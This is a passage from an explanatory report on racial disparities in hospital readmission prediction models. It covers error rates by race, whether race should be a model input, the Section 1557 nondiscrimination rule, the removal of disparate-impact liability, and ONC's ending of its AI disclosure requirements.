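| False negative rate, Black patients | 66 of 148 (45%) | 74 of 148 (50%) |
| False negative rate, White patients | 70 of 128 (55%) | 64 of 128 (50%) |
| Flagged patients who return, both groups | 140 | 138 |

Forty Black patients with a 20% risk would lose their calls to 40 White patients with a 15% risk. A policy meant to treat the groups equally would therefore move help from the group that is readmitted more often to patients who need it less. Total readmissions would barely change. If calls prevent 10% of readmissions among flagged patients, the hospital would prevent 13.8 readmissions instead of 14.

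The hospital could lower only the White threshold so that no Black patients lose calls. To bring the White false negative rate down to 45%, it would have to flag about 127 more White patients, including some from the lowest-risk group, and would find 13 more who are readmitted.

The comparison also depends on the records being accurate. If another 20 Black patients needed inpatient care but were never admitted, and the model flagged none of them, it would have missed 86 of the 168 Black patients who needed that care, or 51%. Most of the apparent difference would then disappear, and equalising the recorded rates would leave these patients worse off.

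Wang and colleagues judged the usual thresholds reasonable in Maryland, so there is little reason to replace them with separate thresholds for each race, at least where the model already flags a larger share of Black patients.

### Choosing patients by expected benefit

A hospital can also rank patients by how much it expects a nurse's call to lower their risk. Kaiser's data suggested this could prevent more readmissions, but the later trial in low-risk patients found no clear benefit.

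Estimating benefit requires records of similar patients with and without the program, preferably from a trial. The records must include enough Black patients to show whether the program helps them as much as it helps White patients. Simulated schemes that decide who stays in a hospital bed by expected benefit have the same requirements. A hospital could start by randomly assigning calls among patients just below its threshold, who would otherwise get none.

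### Whether race should be an input

Opponents of using race argue that it builds past inequality into the score. Race does not itself cause complications, so any weight the model gives it must reflect something else, such as poor follow-up or doctors' reluctance to admit Black patients. The model would then treat the results of that inequality as a fixed trait of Black patients.

In the 2026 study of emergency patients in Boston, race lowered the model's predicted chance of admission for Black patients. If doctors were wrongly sending Black patients home, a hospital that relied on those predictions could repeat the mistake. But the model predicted admission from the emergency department, not readmission.

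Supporters of including race in prediction models reply that leaving it out can make predictions less accurate for Black patients. In the four-state study of joint replacement, recorded illness explained none of the racial gap. A model with only that information would predict about 57 readmissions among 1,000 Black patients when 75 occurred, and adding race would correct the total.

Tests of readmission models give mixed evidence on whether to include race. LACE does not use race, and in Florida the Black patients it flagged were readmitted more often than the White patients it flagged. Adding race would probably have made its predictions more accurate. The Veterans Affairs model also omitted race, but showed no clear racial difference in calibration after surgery. Adisa's Boston readmission model included race and had nearly equal false negative rates across racial groups, but only refitting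 the model without race would show whether including it was the reason.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' smaller model, which predicted cost rather than readmission, did better without race. It also omitted age, sex and past spending, so the improvement can't be credited to leaving out race alone.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because race improves a prediction only if a racial gap remains after accounting for the other inputs. In the 2026 study of four abdominal operations, almost no gap remained, so race would have added very little to a model with the same information, but it could add a lot after joint replacement.

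The effect of including race in a model also depends on how the score is used. In a joint-replacement model, including race would direct more follow-up calls to Black patients, but some could be denied surgery if surgeons used the score to decide whom to operate on. Including race in Medicare's penalty formula could excuse poor care.

A hospital can test whether to include race by fitting the model with and without it and comparing calibration in each racial group. If leaving race out makes no difference, there is little reason to include it. If it does make a difference, the hospital should look for the factors race is a proxy for, such as the lack of a regular doctor, and try to measure them directly. Until it can, leaving race out means using a model known to underestimate some Black patients' risk.

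### What Section 1557 requires

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, which include nearly every hospital. In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools".

The term covers any tool a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a law firm's guide, explains that the term includes both software and paper flowcharts for sorting patients. A readmission score that determines who gets a follow-up call fits this definition whether a computer calculates it or a nurse adds up the points. Medicare's penalty formula doesn't fit it, because the formula sets payments rather than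 guiding a patient's care.

The provision, § 92.210, has three parts:

- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input.
- For each tool it finds, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The last two duties began in May 2025. The rule does not forbid using race as an input, and it does not require equal error rates or any other specific test.

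The duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, not its results. Adisa's model uses race, so a hospital that adopted it would have to look for ways to reduce the risk of discrimination. LACE has no race, age or sex item, so a hospital might never have to examine it under the second part, even though its error rates differ by race. The general ban still applies. But the rule gives hospitals a reason to prefer models without race, even when leaving race out makes predictions worse for Black patients.

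A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The official notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list Section 92.210 among the affected provisions, and it states that the rest of the rule remains in force. In June 2026, HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections against race discrimination. There appears to be no public enforcement case about a readmission score.

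### Unequal results without intent

A separate change in July 2026 may make the ban harder to enforce. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids race discrimination in programs that receive federal money. For decades, HHS's Title VI regulations covered policies that harm one racial group more than another, even unintentionally, which is called disparate impact. A readmission model that left Black patients with too few calls could have a disparate impact.

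HHS removed disparate-impact liability from those regulations, effective immediately. It argued that the law prohibits only intentional discrimination and that the old provisions encouraged hospitals to make decisions by race to avoid trouble. Its civil rights office will still consider statistical differences as evidence of intent. The Justice Department had made a similar change in December 2025. NHeLP, a health law advocacy group, objected that the old protections let people challenge unequal access to care without proving intent.

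Intentional discrimination is hard to prove when a model produces the difference in treatment. A hospital that buys a risk score to prevent readmissions rarely intends to harm Black patients, although continuing to use the score after an audit has found such harm might look more like intent. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

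LeadingAge, an association of service providers for older people, says the July change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear whether HHS would still act against a decision support tool only because its results were unequal.

The same rule makes some of the technical remedies legally riskier. LeadingAge reports that HHS also deleted a provision that let organizations give race special consideration to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital that set a lower threshold for Black patients would be intentionally treating people differently by race, and could no longer cite that provision in its defence. Changing the label or adding information about help at home does not carry the same risk, because the model can treat patients in the same circumstances alike.

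### Disclosure until December 28

Hospitals often get prediction models from the company that supplies their health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies this software. In January 2024, it published a rule that set new requirements for decision support (ONC, 2024). According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, the requirements were meant to let users judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid and safe, and certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals.

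Since January 2025, suppliers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to make 31 pieces of information available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The information includes who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, whether it uses race as an input, how well it performs, how it was tested for fairness and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage the tools' risks. The requirement does not cover models that a hospital builds for itself.

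ONC has decided to end the disclosure requirements for AI tools. Its proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed all of them, along with 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it still eliminates the AI disclosures. According to the official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28. Nonalgorithmic gives the date as December 28, so the requirements are still in force in early December 2026, with about three weeks left.

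ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some pointed out that the disclosures' main readers are the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not bedside doctors. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal safeguard for them.

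That safeguard works less well without the disclosures, because a hospital has to make reasonable efforts to learn whether a tool uses race, and the supplier is the obvious source. From December 28, hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for it again whenever the supplier updates the model. A large health system can insist on this more easily than a small hospital with one available supplier.

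The most useful figures to request for a readmission model are its false negative rate, false positive rate and calibration for Black and White patients separately, along with the number of readmissions behind each figure. Few hospitals operate on enough Black patients to produce reliable figures on their own. A supplier whose model runs in dozens of hospitals could combine their results, if the hospitals agreed to share them.
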